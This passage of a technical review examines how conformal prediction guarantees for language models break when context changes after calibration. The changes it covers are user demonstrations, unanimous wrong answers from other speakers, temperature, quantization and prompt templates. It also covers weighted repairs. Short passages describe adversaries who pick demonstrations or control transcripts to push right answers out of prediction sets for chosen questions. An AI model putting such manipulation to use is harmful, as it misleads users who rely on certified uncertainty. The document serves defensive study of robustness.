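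Suppose zero-shot coverage is 90%, and each of ten demonstration sets pushes the right answer out of the prediction set for a separate 5% of the questions. Coverage falls to 85% if a user keeps the same demonstrations for every question, but to 40% if the user picks the most harmful ones for each question. Testing the ten demonstration sets one at a time would reveal only the 5-point loss.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) studies a general version of this problem, in which people alter a model's input in their own interest while the right answer stays the same. The method scores each calibration case under the worst alteration from a set specified in advance. Coverage then holds for every alteration in that set. To apply this to demonstrations, an operator would have to specify everything a user might plausibly put in the prompt.

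### Score-mechanism shift and the coverage gap

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, use the term score-mechanism shift for a change in how a model scores the same question. Under this shift, questions have the same distribution in calibration and deployment, but the surrounding context changes the distribution of the score given the question. They studied contexts in which other models appear to agree on a wrong answer, and they note that user-supplied context raises the same problem.

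They illustrate this with a system that returns a set of every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.42. On its own, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, so the set contains it. After reading the other models' replies, the model gives the right answer 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70. The set then contains only the wrong answer, so the system appears certain of it.

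Hu and Su also derive an exact expression for the lost coverage. For each question, let s₀ be the right answer's score without the context and s₁ its score with it, and let τ be the threshold. We can split coverage in each condition according to what happens to the same question in the other:

P(s₀ ≤ τ) = P(s₀ ≤ τ and s₁ ≤ τ) + P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁)

P(s₁ ≤ τ) = P(s₀ ≤ τ and s₁ ≤ τ) + P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared term and leaves

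coverage gap = P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀).

The gap is therefore the share of questions whose right answer the context pushes out of the set, minus the share whose right answer it pulls in. This holds for any context and any direction of change. Here is an example with 1,000 questions:

| | In the set with demonstrations | Not in the set with demonstrations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set zero-shot | 780 | 120 | 900 |
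| Not in the set zero-shot | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The demonstrations remove 120 right answers and add 30, so coverage falls from 90% to 81%. In Hu and Su's main experiment, the shares removed and added were 19.8% and 3.2%.

Coverage changes only when scores cross the threshold. A context could raise every score substantially without reducing coverage, or raise a few scores slightly and reduce it a lot, if those scores were just below the threshold. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the coverage gap. If the demonstrations had removed the right answer from 80 prediction sets and added it to 80 others, coverage would still be 90%.

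With abstention, too, the joint error rises by the share of questions on which the system starts to give a wrong answer, minus the share on which it stops. Suppose a system gives wrong answers to 90 of 1,000 questions. Demonstrations turn 25 right answers and 40 abstentions into wrong answers, but they also correct 15 wrong answers and replace 10 with abstentions. The system now gives 90 + 25 + 40 − 15 − 10 = 130 wrong answers, so the joint error rises from 9% to 13%. Selective error is harder to track because the number of questions answered also changes.

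An operator who hasn't scored the same questions with and without demonstrations can still bound the gap by comparing distributions. Barber and colleagues bound it using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This bound is useless for prompts because a bare question can always be distinguished from one with eight demonstrations, so the distance is 1. Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that compares only the scores, which may overlap a great deal even though the prompts don't.

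Even the total variation distance between the score distributions can overstate the loss of coverage. Suppose the zero-shot scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and the scores with demonstrations over 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on. The two distributions share no values, so their total variation distance is 1, yet no threshold could lose more than about 2 points of coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of scores at or below any one value. In this example, that distance is 0.02.

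### Changes in temperature and numerical precision

The score can also change when the prompt stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser define inference-time model shift as a change in the distribution of scores caused by how the operator runs the model, while the questions, right answers and trained model stay fixed. They consider quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most probable outputs.

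Changing the temperature can remove the right answer from the set without changing the order of the options. Suppose a model gives four single-token options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.18. The set then includes the second option, which is the right answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. The second option still ranks second, but its probability is now below 0.18, so the set no longer includes it.

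In their definitions, Doula and Mühlhäuser compare the overall distributions of scores, whereas Hu and Su compare the distributions for a given question. A context could make easy questions hard and an equal number of hard questions easy, so that the two groups exchange score distributions. This would be a score-mechanism shift, but it would leave the overall distribution unchanged. With independent draws, marginal coverage would also stay at the target, although people who ask the formerly easy questions would get worse coverage than before.

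Settings are easier to deal with than demonstrations because an operator can list the possible settings but not every demonstration a user might write. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested 12 combinations of temperature and precision, and an operator could calibrate separately for each.

### Whether the context is part of the input

Hu and Su take the question alone as the input because, they argue, operators calibrate on questions and offer a guarantee about questions. On this view, demonstrations change the rule by which the model scores questions but don't shift the input. The same questions arrive as often as before and have the same right answers.

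One could instead treat the whole prompt as the input. A model with frozen weights scores every prompt by the same rule, so the second step of the proof holds again. The first step fails, because the deployment prompts contain demonstrations and the calibration prompts did not. If the right answer to each prompt stays the same, this is a covariate shift over the space of prompts, which is larger than the space of questions.

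What the certificate guarantees depends on whether the input is defined as the question or the whole prompt, although the system's answers and coverage are the same under both definitions. If the input is the question, the certificate guarantees that the set will contain the right answer for 90% of the questions people ask. That seems to include questions asked with demonstrations, and the guarantee is false for those if the demonstrations push too many right answers out of the set. If the input is the prompt, the certificate covers only prompts like those in the calibration set. After zero-shot calibration these are all bare questions, so the guarantee can be true but does not apply to a user who adds demonstrations. Operators could avoid the confusion by stating the condition, for example "90% coverage on questions asked without demonstrations".

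Whether the input is the question or the whole prompt also affects which repairs are available. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is always 1 if the input is the question, so the weights change nothing, but it can vary if the input is the prompt. Hu and Su object that no fixed ratio exists when an attacker can change the context after seeing the defender's estimate. Their objection is convincing for attackers but weaker for ordinary users, whose demonstrations may follow a stable distribution. Even then, a zero-shot calibration set contains no prompts with demonstrations, so the operator has none to weight more heavily.

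### Demonstrations that change the right answer

So far we have assumed that the right answer depends only on the question. Csillag and colleagues make the same assumption in their setting and acknowledge that it is restrictive. But users often write demonstrations to show what they count as right. For instance, a support team might label a message "urgent" only if it mentions a refund, and expect the model to do the same.

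Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, ran two kinds of experiment with altered labels. In the first, some or all of the demonstrations had incorrect labels and the model was still expected to give the original correct answer, so following the demonstrations counted as an error. In the second, they swapped the labels consistently, for example "hate" for "non-hate", and counted the swapped label as correct. All their models, which had roughly one billion parameters, learned the swapped tasks to some extent.

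Suppose a user swaps "positive" and "negative" in their demonstrations and then submits 100 reviews. The system answers all of them, using the user's labels for 80 and the operator's ordinary labels for 20. It therefore makes 80 errors by the operator's labels and 20 by the user's. If the system instead ignored the demonstrations and got 95 reviews right by the ordinary labels, it would make 5 errors by the operator's labels and 95 by the user's, so a certificate of at most 10% error would hold under the operator's labels but not under the user's.

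The prompt may not be enough to determine which count is appropriate. Wynn and colleagues give the example of a busy nurse who marks a non-urgent case as urgent by mistake. The model should disregard that label, so their method measures errors against the original labels. But a hospital that had changed its definition of "urgent" could send the same demonstration and want the model to follow it. The right answer depends on what the user intended, so even an operator who treats the whole prompt as the input cannot assume that each prompt has a single right answer.

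Some measures of whether models adopt a new rule also need careful interpretation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports that models given demonstrations with reversed sentiment labels never achieved "semantic override", defined as a prediction matching both the true label and the reversed one. With only two labels, no prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

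Users may also introduce labels that the operator never considered. If the operator's system scores only "positive" and "negative" but the user's demonstrations use "keep" and "discard", the prediction set cannot contain the answer the user wants. However, a model can adopt new wording without adopting a wrong answer. In experiments with labels such as "very positive", Liu separated the tendency to copy a label's format from the tendency to copy its meaning. A model that calls a bad review "very negative" after seeing only "very positive" has copied the format but still judged the review correctly.

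To certify accuracy under the user's definition, an operator would need calibration questions labeled by that definition. Relabeling is easy if the user has swapped two names and said so. If the operator knows the definition only from eight demonstrations, they have to guess how it applies to every other question, and wrong guesses become errors in the calibration labels.

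## Measured losses of coverage when the context changes

When the context changes after calibration, the proof no longer applies, so coverage has to be measured. No published study appears to have done this for demonstrations supplied by users. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed what other speakers in a conversation say, the model's settings, or the operator's prompt template after calibration. Some of these changes caused large losses of coverage, while others had little effect or raised it.

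### When other speakers agree on an answer

Hu and Su tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Each model first answered every question alone, then saw it again followed by six one-line messages in which invented speakers said which option they favored. The speakers were unanimously wrong, unanimously right or mixed.

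Hu and Su set the threshold using the answers the models gave on their own to half of the questions. They then measured coverage on the other half, with and without the messages, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits. The table shows coverage averaged over three runs.

| What the model saw | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
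| Six speakers, all wrong | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Six speakers, mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Six speakers, all right | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Only the unanimously wrong transcript reduced coverage. In the first run, the unanimously right transcript removed the right answer from the prediction set in 3.9% of cases but added it in 7.3%.

The three runs used the same questions with different speakers and wording, and coverage after the wrong transcript stayed between 73.5% and 74.2%. Giving one speaker a title such as "lab supervisor" also made little difference. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact messages, but these runs don't show how much it would vary with other questions.

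Coverage fell by 16 percentage points at a 10% error level and by about 9 at a 5% level. At a 1% level the loss disappeared, because the threshold was so loose that the sets excluded almost nothing. In a larger experiment with six models and seven types of task, coverage at the 10% level fell further, to 69.8%. The loss was about 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 25 on the harder MMLU-Pro.

### Differences between models

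The 74% average combines very different results for the four models. It depends on one threshold shared by all four, so Hu and Su repeated the analysis with a separate threshold for each model. The table also gives each model's average probability of the right answer when it answered alone, and how much the wrong transcript changed that probability.

| Model | Probability of right answer, alone | Change with wrong transcript | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
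|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | −0.15 | 90.6% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | −0.23 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | −0.38 | 99.3% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | −0.75 | 37.5% | 61% |

Llama's coverage holds up under the shared threshold only because the other three models make that threshold very low. Those models each gave the right answer a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of questions, even when they answered alone. To include 90% of right answers, the shared threshold had to admit any option with a probability of at least about 0.0004. Llama rarely gives the right answer a probability that low, so its right answers stayed in the sets even after losing most of their probability. With a threshold set for Llama alone, about 0.013, its coverage fell to 72%.

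Separate thresholds also raised coverage at the 5% error level, to between 88% and 92% for the models that had lost the most, against a target of 95%. Most of the loss at that level therefore came from sharing a threshold. At the 10% level, however, three of the four models fell far below the target even with separate thresholds.

A model's confidence when it answers alone poorly predicts how much coverage it will lose. Gemma and Qwen had nearly the same average confidence in the right answer, but Gemma kept its coverage and Qwen lost about 29 points. Qwen2.5-32B was more confident than any of the four smaller models, but its coverage fell to 63%.

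The rate at which a model switched to the speakers' answer predicted its coverage after the wrong transcript better than its accuracy without the transcript did. Across six models, the rank correlation between switching rate and coverage was −0.89 on the two original benchmarks and −0.71 on the seven tasks. For accuracy, the correlations were −0.20 and +0.37. Six models are too few to settle the ranking, but the results suggest that an operator has to test a model with the context in question and can't rely on its ordinary accuracy.

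### Losses among low-confidence questions

Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities for each option. The combined system's coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7% when it was given a wrong transcript in which one speaker had a title. They then grouped the questions by the probability the system had assigned to the right answer without a transcript.

| Questions, from lowest to highest probability | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong transcript |
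|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |

Coverage fell most in the second group, where the right answer had barely qualified for the set and a small drop in its probability was enough to remove it. In the lowest group, most right answers were already missing, so coverage could not fall much further. The transcript lowered the probability of the system's own wrong answer, and part of that probability went to the right one.

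The 76% average is 14 points below the target, so anyone who measured it would notice the loss, although Hu and Su describe that average as reassuring to an operator. Gemma is a better example of a hidden loss, because its overall coverage stayed at 90% while coverage in its own second group fell from 87% to 71%. Hu and Su also found that someone who controls the transcript can concentrate the loss on chosen questions while overall coverage changes much less.

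The figures for the second group are imprecise. This part of the experiment used 1,200 model-question pairs, or 300 questions for the combined system. Each random split tested about 150 questions, with only about 15 in the second group, and coverage in that group had a standard deviation of about 20 points across splits. The drop in coverage is more certain than its size, since coverage in this group also fell for each of the four models separately, by 10 to 51 points.

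### From prediction sets to wrong answers

Hu and Su tested an abstention rule from earlier research on debates between models. The system answers if its prediction set contains a single option and otherwise passes the question to a human. The combined system answered 44.6% of questions without a transcript but only 9.2% with the wrong one, so the wrong transcript mostly made it abstain more often.

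But many of the answers it still gave were wrong. In a typical split, the transcript changed the system's top answer from right to wrong on 64 questions. On about 8 of these (12.1%), the set contained only the wrong option, so the system gave that answer. If the split had 150 test questions, the system answered about 14 of them, so more than half of its answers were wrong. Because it answered 9.2% of the questions, its joint error could not have exceeded 9.2%, and a 10% limit on joint error would still have held.

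Single models did worse by this measure. Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer on 28.7% of the questions where the combined system's top answer had flipped, and Qwen2.5-32B did so on 71.4%. Gemma's rate was close to zero because its sets rarely shrank to one option.

### Why adaptive prediction sets looked robust

The results so far use one minus an option's probability as its score. For adaptive prediction sets, the system instead ranks the options from most to least probable and scores each one by the total probability of everything ranked at or above it. The set therefore grows until its total probability reaches the threshold.

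With adaptive sets, the transcript changed coverage among comparable low-confidence questions by only −3 to +6 points. The sets averaged 4.0 of the 4 options, so they could exclude almost no right answers, and the small change is little evidence of robustness.

The sets were this large because the models were sometimes confidently wrong. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.9995, the right answer has a score above 0.9995. When this happens on more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold has to be nearly 1 to reach 90% coverage. The threshold in Hu and Su's experiment was 0.9997. A system that used these adaptive sets and answered only when the set had one option would have answered 4.5% of questions, even without a transcript.

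### Changes in the model's settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser audited changes in temperature and numerical precision while keeping the prompt template fixed. They tested eight open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using 12 configurations that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. In the main comparison, every model ran in a four-bit format at a temperature of 0.5. The threshold came either from that configuration or from one of the other 11.

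| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

These figures are averages over the eight models. The last column uses the worst of the 11 mismatched thresholds for each model. On MMLU-Pro, every model's coverage fell far below the 0.90 target. On MobileActions, where a model chooses an action on a phone, the average loss was under half a percentage point.

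The averages mostly reflect differences in temperature, because nine of the 11 mismatched configurations have a different temperature from the one in use and only two differ in precision alone. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either kind of change is enough to reduce coverage. But their averages over precision levels include thresholds from other temperatures, so they don't isolate the effect of precision.

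The size of the prediction sets could mislead a user. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the sets contained an average of 7.1 options with matched thresholds and 2.6 with the worst mismatched threshold. The smaller sets would have made the system look much more certain, even though they missed the right answer about half the time.

Mismatch can also produce the opposite symptom. In the main comparison on DBPedia-14, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, Qwen2.5-7B had higher coverage with mismatched thresholds than with the matched one (0.946 against 0.908). But when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures, the worst mismatched thresholds gave Qwen2.5-7B a coverage of only 0.220. The sets contained an average of 0.222 options, so at least 78% of them were empty. An operator would notice that many empty sets without knowing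 any right answers.

Adaptive sets still lost coverage in this audit. On CommonsenseQA, their coverage was 98% on average with matched thresholds and 82% with the worst mismatched ones. The matched sets held 3.7 of the 5 options on average, so they could exclude the right answer.

### Abstention error after a change of template

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report the closest direct measurement of abstention error in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They set a 10% limit on selective error for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge. They calibrated the threshold on prompts that used a standard template with demonstrations, then applied it to answers from two other templates, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one written in formal academic language. In the table below, the last column is the product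 of the other two.

| Template | Answer rate | Selective error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, used for calibration | 86.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Formal | 90.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |

The formal template had almost no effect. A half-point difference in selective error could easily be chance, since selective error varied by about 2 points between random splits in a separate test with the standard template. With the reasoning template, selective error was twice the permitted level, and joint error would also have exceeded a 10% limit.

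Salem and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning template making the model spread its probability more widely over the options. That would explain why the system abstained more often, but not why a larger share of the answers it still gave were wrong. With the standard template, the model was wrong on only 12.6% of questions when it answered all of them. The reasoning template must therefore have made the model less accurate, made its confidence a worse guide to its errors, or both.

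In the same paper, Salem and colleagues kept the template but raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. Average selective error was 9.9%, just inside the limit. Rewording the prompt did much more harm in this case than a moderate shift toward harder questions.

### What these experiments don't test

None of these experiments varies the demonstrations that a user adds after calibration. Demonstrations influence a model less directly than transcripts of other speakers, because they answer other questions rather than the one the model has to answer. Good demonstrations might raise coverage, as the correct transcripts did. But demonstrations can also introduce new labels or make a model more willing to decline, which Hu and Su's transcripts weren't designed to do. The loss from demonstrations could therefore be larger or smaller than the 16 points that Hu and Su measured.

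Several conformal experiments include demonstrations, but they calibrate and test under the same conditions. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) put up to five demonstrations in each prompt and used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. Huang and colleagues used 100 labeled examples for calibration, and some of their scoring methods retrieve demonstrations by a fixed rule. Their average coverage was within one percentage point of the target on all seven datasets. This supports the claim that an operator can use demonstrations safely by treating them as part of the system, but it doesn't show what happens when a user chooses them after calibration.

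The term "prompt shift" can also be misleading. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses it for changes over time in the questions and requests a model receives. Its experiments reorder streams of benchmark questions and other prompts for small models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, but don't vary the demonstrations given with a question.

There also appear to be no published tests of this kind on 2026 frontier models. The largest model in the transcript and settings experiments has 32 billion parameters. Stronger models may also lose coverage, since this model lost more than most of the smaller ones and much newer models also follow misleading demonstrations.

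Closed models are harder to test because many conformal scores need the probability of each option, which these models don't always provide. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) computed conformal scores for models in the GPT family from the token probabilities that the provider's interface returns. It split each dataset into calibration and test questions, so it too measures coverage in the matched case.

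An experimenter could test directly, without new theory, whether a guarantee survives user demonstrations. They would set a threshold on zero-shot answers, then score the same test questions zero-shot and with many sets of demonstrations that differ in number, order, labels and correctness. With 1,000 questions and 50 sets, this would take about 50,000 short model calls. The experimenter should report coverage and joint error for each set, because an average could hide a set that breaks the guarantee.

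## Reweighting the calibration data

A calibration set can still contain useful cases when its mix of prompts differs from the mix in deployment. Suppose 20% of an operator's calibration prompts contain demonstrations, but half of the prompts in deployment do. At a threshold of 0.82, the prediction sets contain the right answer for 94% of zero-shot prompts and 74% of prompts with demonstrations. Coverage is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90% on the calibration mix but only 84% in deployment. If the operator gives the calibration prompts with demonstrations more weight, so that both kinds contribute equally, weighted coverage on the calibration set is also 84%. The operator can then loosen the threshold until weighted coverage reaches 90%.

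Weighted conformal prediction turns this idea into a guarantee under covariate shift.

### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by its likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much more probable the input x is in deployment than in calibration. In the example above, a prompt with demonstrations has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a zero-shot prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With split conformal prediction, the method has four steps:

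1. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration cases, as usual.
2. Compute the weight of each calibration input and of the new input x. Let W be the sum of all n + 1 weights.
3. Put a mass of w(xᵢ)/W on the i-th calibration score and the remaining mass, w(x)/W, at infinity.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest value with at least 1 − α of the mass at or below it, and keep every candidate answer whose score does not exceed it.

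The mass at infinity stands in for the new case's score, which the operator doesn't know. If all the weights are equal, every mass is 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the ordinary one. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so the operator needs to know only their relative sizes.

The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is an independent draw from another. The right answer to a given input must have the same distribution in both. Any input that can occur in deployment must also be able to occur in calibration, and the operator must know the likelihood ratio.

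The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose someone lists 100 cases, 99 from calibration and one new, without saying which is new. Under exchangeability, each case has a 1/100 chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is the case's weight divided by the sum of all 100 weights, because an input that is more common in deployment than in calibration is more likely to be the new one. The new score therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the weighted 90th percentile of the 100 scores. Replacing the new score with infinity when computing this threshold can only raise it, so the chance remains at least 90%.

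The new input's weight strongly affects the threshold. The table shows this effect at a 10% error level when 99 calibration cases each have a weight of 1.

| Weight of the new input | Mass at infinity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest score |
| 3 | 2.9% | 92nd |
| 6 | 5.7% | 95th |
| 11 | 10.0% | 99th |
| 12 | 10.8% | Infinite |

When the weight exceeds 11, more than 10% of the mass is at infinity, so no finite threshold has 90% of the mass below it. The prediction set then contains every option, and a system that answers only when one option remains must abstain. Abstaining is reasonable when a kind of prompt is much rarer in calibration than in deployment.

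Conformal risk control has a weighted version too. It chooses the smallest confidence threshold for which

(total weight of wrong calibration answers + w(x)) / W ≤ α.

With 99 calibration weights of 1 and a new weight of 6, the condition allows at most 4 wrong answers on the calibration set, compared with 9 in the unweighted case. If the new weight is above 11, no threshold meets the condition, even with no wrong answers.

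Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data so that the likelihood ratio was known, then averaged coverage over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases. Coverage rose to 90.8% with weights from the true likelihood ratio and 91.0% with estimated weights. But these inputs had five variables, far fewer than a prompt would need.

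### Effective sample size and overlap

In the same experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than it did without a shift. Unequal weights make the threshold depend on fewer cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single case has nearly all the weight. In the wing experiment, unweighted conformal prediction with n_eff calibration points and no shift produced almost the same spread in coverage as the weighted method.

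The next table shows the effective sample size for 100 calibration prompts when half of the deployment prompts contain demonstrations. The last column is the mass at infinity for a new prompt with demonstrations.

| Calibration prompts with demonstrations | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Mass at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 64 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 36 | 4.8% |
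| 5 | 10 | 19 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25 | 8 | 20.0% |

If only two calibration prompts contain demonstrations, anyone who supplies demonstrations gets a set containing every option, although zero-shot users still get useful sets. If none do, the overlap condition fails and the theorem does not apply. If every deployment prompt had demonstrations, the zero-shot calibration cases would have a weight of zero, and the method would reduce to ordinary conformal prediction on the remaining cases. Reweighting only changes how much existing calibration prompts count, so it can't replace labeled prompts that contain demonstrations.

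The effective sample size shrinks further when prompts differ from the calibration data in many ways at once. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives this size as roughly the number of calibration points divided by the average squared weight, after scaling the weights to average 1. If several independent features of the input shift, their average squared weights multiply.

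Suppose every prompt has eight demonstrations, and deployment users fill each position from only half of the kinds of example found in calibration. Each position doubles the average squared weight, so eight positions multiply it by 2⁸ = 256. A calibration set of 1,000 prompts then has an effective size of about 4, because only about 4 of the prompts match the kinds used in deployment in all eight positions. Even ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 9 cases to exclude any answer at a 10% error level.

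The threshold can be infinite even when the weights are known exactly. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, which used the true ratio, 500 calibration points and an average squared weight of about 500, the threshold was infinite for 38% of test points.

### The cost of estimated weights

Operators rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabeled deployment prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, then weight each input by the classifier's odds that it came from deployment. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

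Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Suppose the calibration set is again 20% prompts with demonstrations, and the operator estimates their share in deployment as 30% when it is really 50%. The estimated weights are 1.5 for prompts with demonstrations and 0.875 for those without, but the true weights are 2.5 and 0.625. The average absolute difference over the calibration distribution is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Under Pournaderi's bound for estimated weights, coverage could fall by up to half of this, or 20 percentage points.

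The actual loss is usually smaller. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) prove a bound whose leading term is the average weight error times half the largest difference in miss rates between inputs. If coverage is 20 points lower with demonstrations than without, an average weight error of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 points. A direct calculation gives the same loss. The operator achieves 90% coverage when 30% of prompts contain demonstrations, and raising that share to 50% reduces coverage to 86%. Weight errors would not reduce coverage if the score had the same distribution for all inputs.

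Lou and Luo also address a weakness of weighted conformal risk control, which bounds the error only on average over calibration sets. Their method multiplies each calibration weight by a random number, recalculates the weighted error at every threshold, and repeats this many times. It then chooses the threshold that gives the smallest prediction sets while keeping the error below the target in 95% of the repetitions. They tested it with a target error of at most 10% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten classes, after making difficult images more common in the test data. The table gives results over 400 trials.

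| Rule | Trials with error above 10% | Average error | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, unweighted | 100% | 15.2% | 2.66 |
| Conformal risk control, weighted | 45.0% | 9.9% | 3.25 |
| Bayesian, weighted | 6.5% | 8.7% | 3.40 |

Weighted conformal risk control met the risk target on average, as its theorem guarantees, but exceeded it in nearly half of the trials. An operator with a single calibration set might prefer the weighted Bayesian method, whose sets were only slightly larger. In another experiment, with ten calibration cases and an effective sample size of about 7, the Bayesian method found no threshold it could certify in 93% of trials.

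These results depended on a classifier that could detect the shift. When Lou and Luo gave it only the raw class probabilities, without summaries such as their entropy, the share of trials above the target rose from 6.5% to 28.0%. The estimated weights were too close to equal, and the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set. An operator can treat a low effective sample size as a sign of poor overlap, but can't conclude from a high one that the weights are right.

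No statistic computed from unlabeled prompts can detect a change in which answers are correct. For example, if users start to label messages "urgent" by a new definition, the classifier, the weights and the effective sample size may all look normal even though the guarantee fails. Lou and Luo conclude that the only way to check is to collect labels and audit the system.

### A bound for any fixed weights

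Barber and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require a likelihood ratio. The operator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, giving more weight to cases they expect to resemble deployment. The new case always has a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance, between 0 and 1, by which the joint distribution of the scores changes when the i-th calibration score and the new score are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. This assurance doesn't extend to weights estimated from the data, which can reduce coverage if they are wrong, even when there has been no shift.

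Fixed weights are useful when some calibration cases come from the current distribution. Suppose an operator keeps labeling prompts, and users started adding demonstrations 300 labeled prompts ago. If each prompt gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the bound limits the loss to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points, provided the distribution has been stable since the change. Barber and colleagues used such weights on Australian electricity records, where conditions drifted over time, and coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0% against a 90% target.

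After zero-shot calibration, however, every calibration case differs equally from a prompt with demonstrations. All the dᵢ have the same value d, so moving weight from one case to another leaves the bound on the loss unchanged. Reducing all the weights together lowers the bound but also moves mass to infinity. The threshold stays finite only if the calibration scores have at least 90% of the mass, and the bound is then at least 0.9d. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss by putting every answer in the set.

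The bound therefore describes how much a shift could reduce coverage but doesn't restore it. An operator can't calculate d from unlabeled prompts, because scoring the right answer requires knowing it. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that when a new case is nothing like the calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Weighting prompts by their meaning

Raw text has too many dimensions for reliable estimates of the likelihood ratio. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from unlabeled deployment prompts by their embeddings, and weight each calibration example by the classifier's odds that its prompt came from deployment.

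Lin and colleagues use embeddings of 384 numbers. With that many, a new prompt can still have a much larger weight than any calibration prompt, which makes the threshold infinite. They therefore replace the new prompt's weight with a constant λ, by default the largest calibration weight. This gives the whole batch a single threshold and keeps the mass at infinity between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), or about 1% to 9% for an effective sample size of 99.

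But they lose the exact guarantee, and coverage can fall below the target by an amount similar to the one in Barber and colleagues' bound. The shortfall is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions and the heavily weighted calibration prompts are close to the new prompt.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models, from series such as Llama-2 and Qwen, on 17 subject groups from MMLU. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for every model, and fell short on more than half of the pairs for several models. Weighting raised every model's median coverage, with the largest gains where ordinary coverage was worst, but made the prediction sets modestly larger. Setting λ below its default left coverage below the target under large shifts,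 while setting it to two or five times the default enlarged the sets rapidly and improved coverage little.

This shows that weighting can help language models when the subject of the questions changes. It doesn't test changes in demonstrations, because all the prompts used the same in-context setup.

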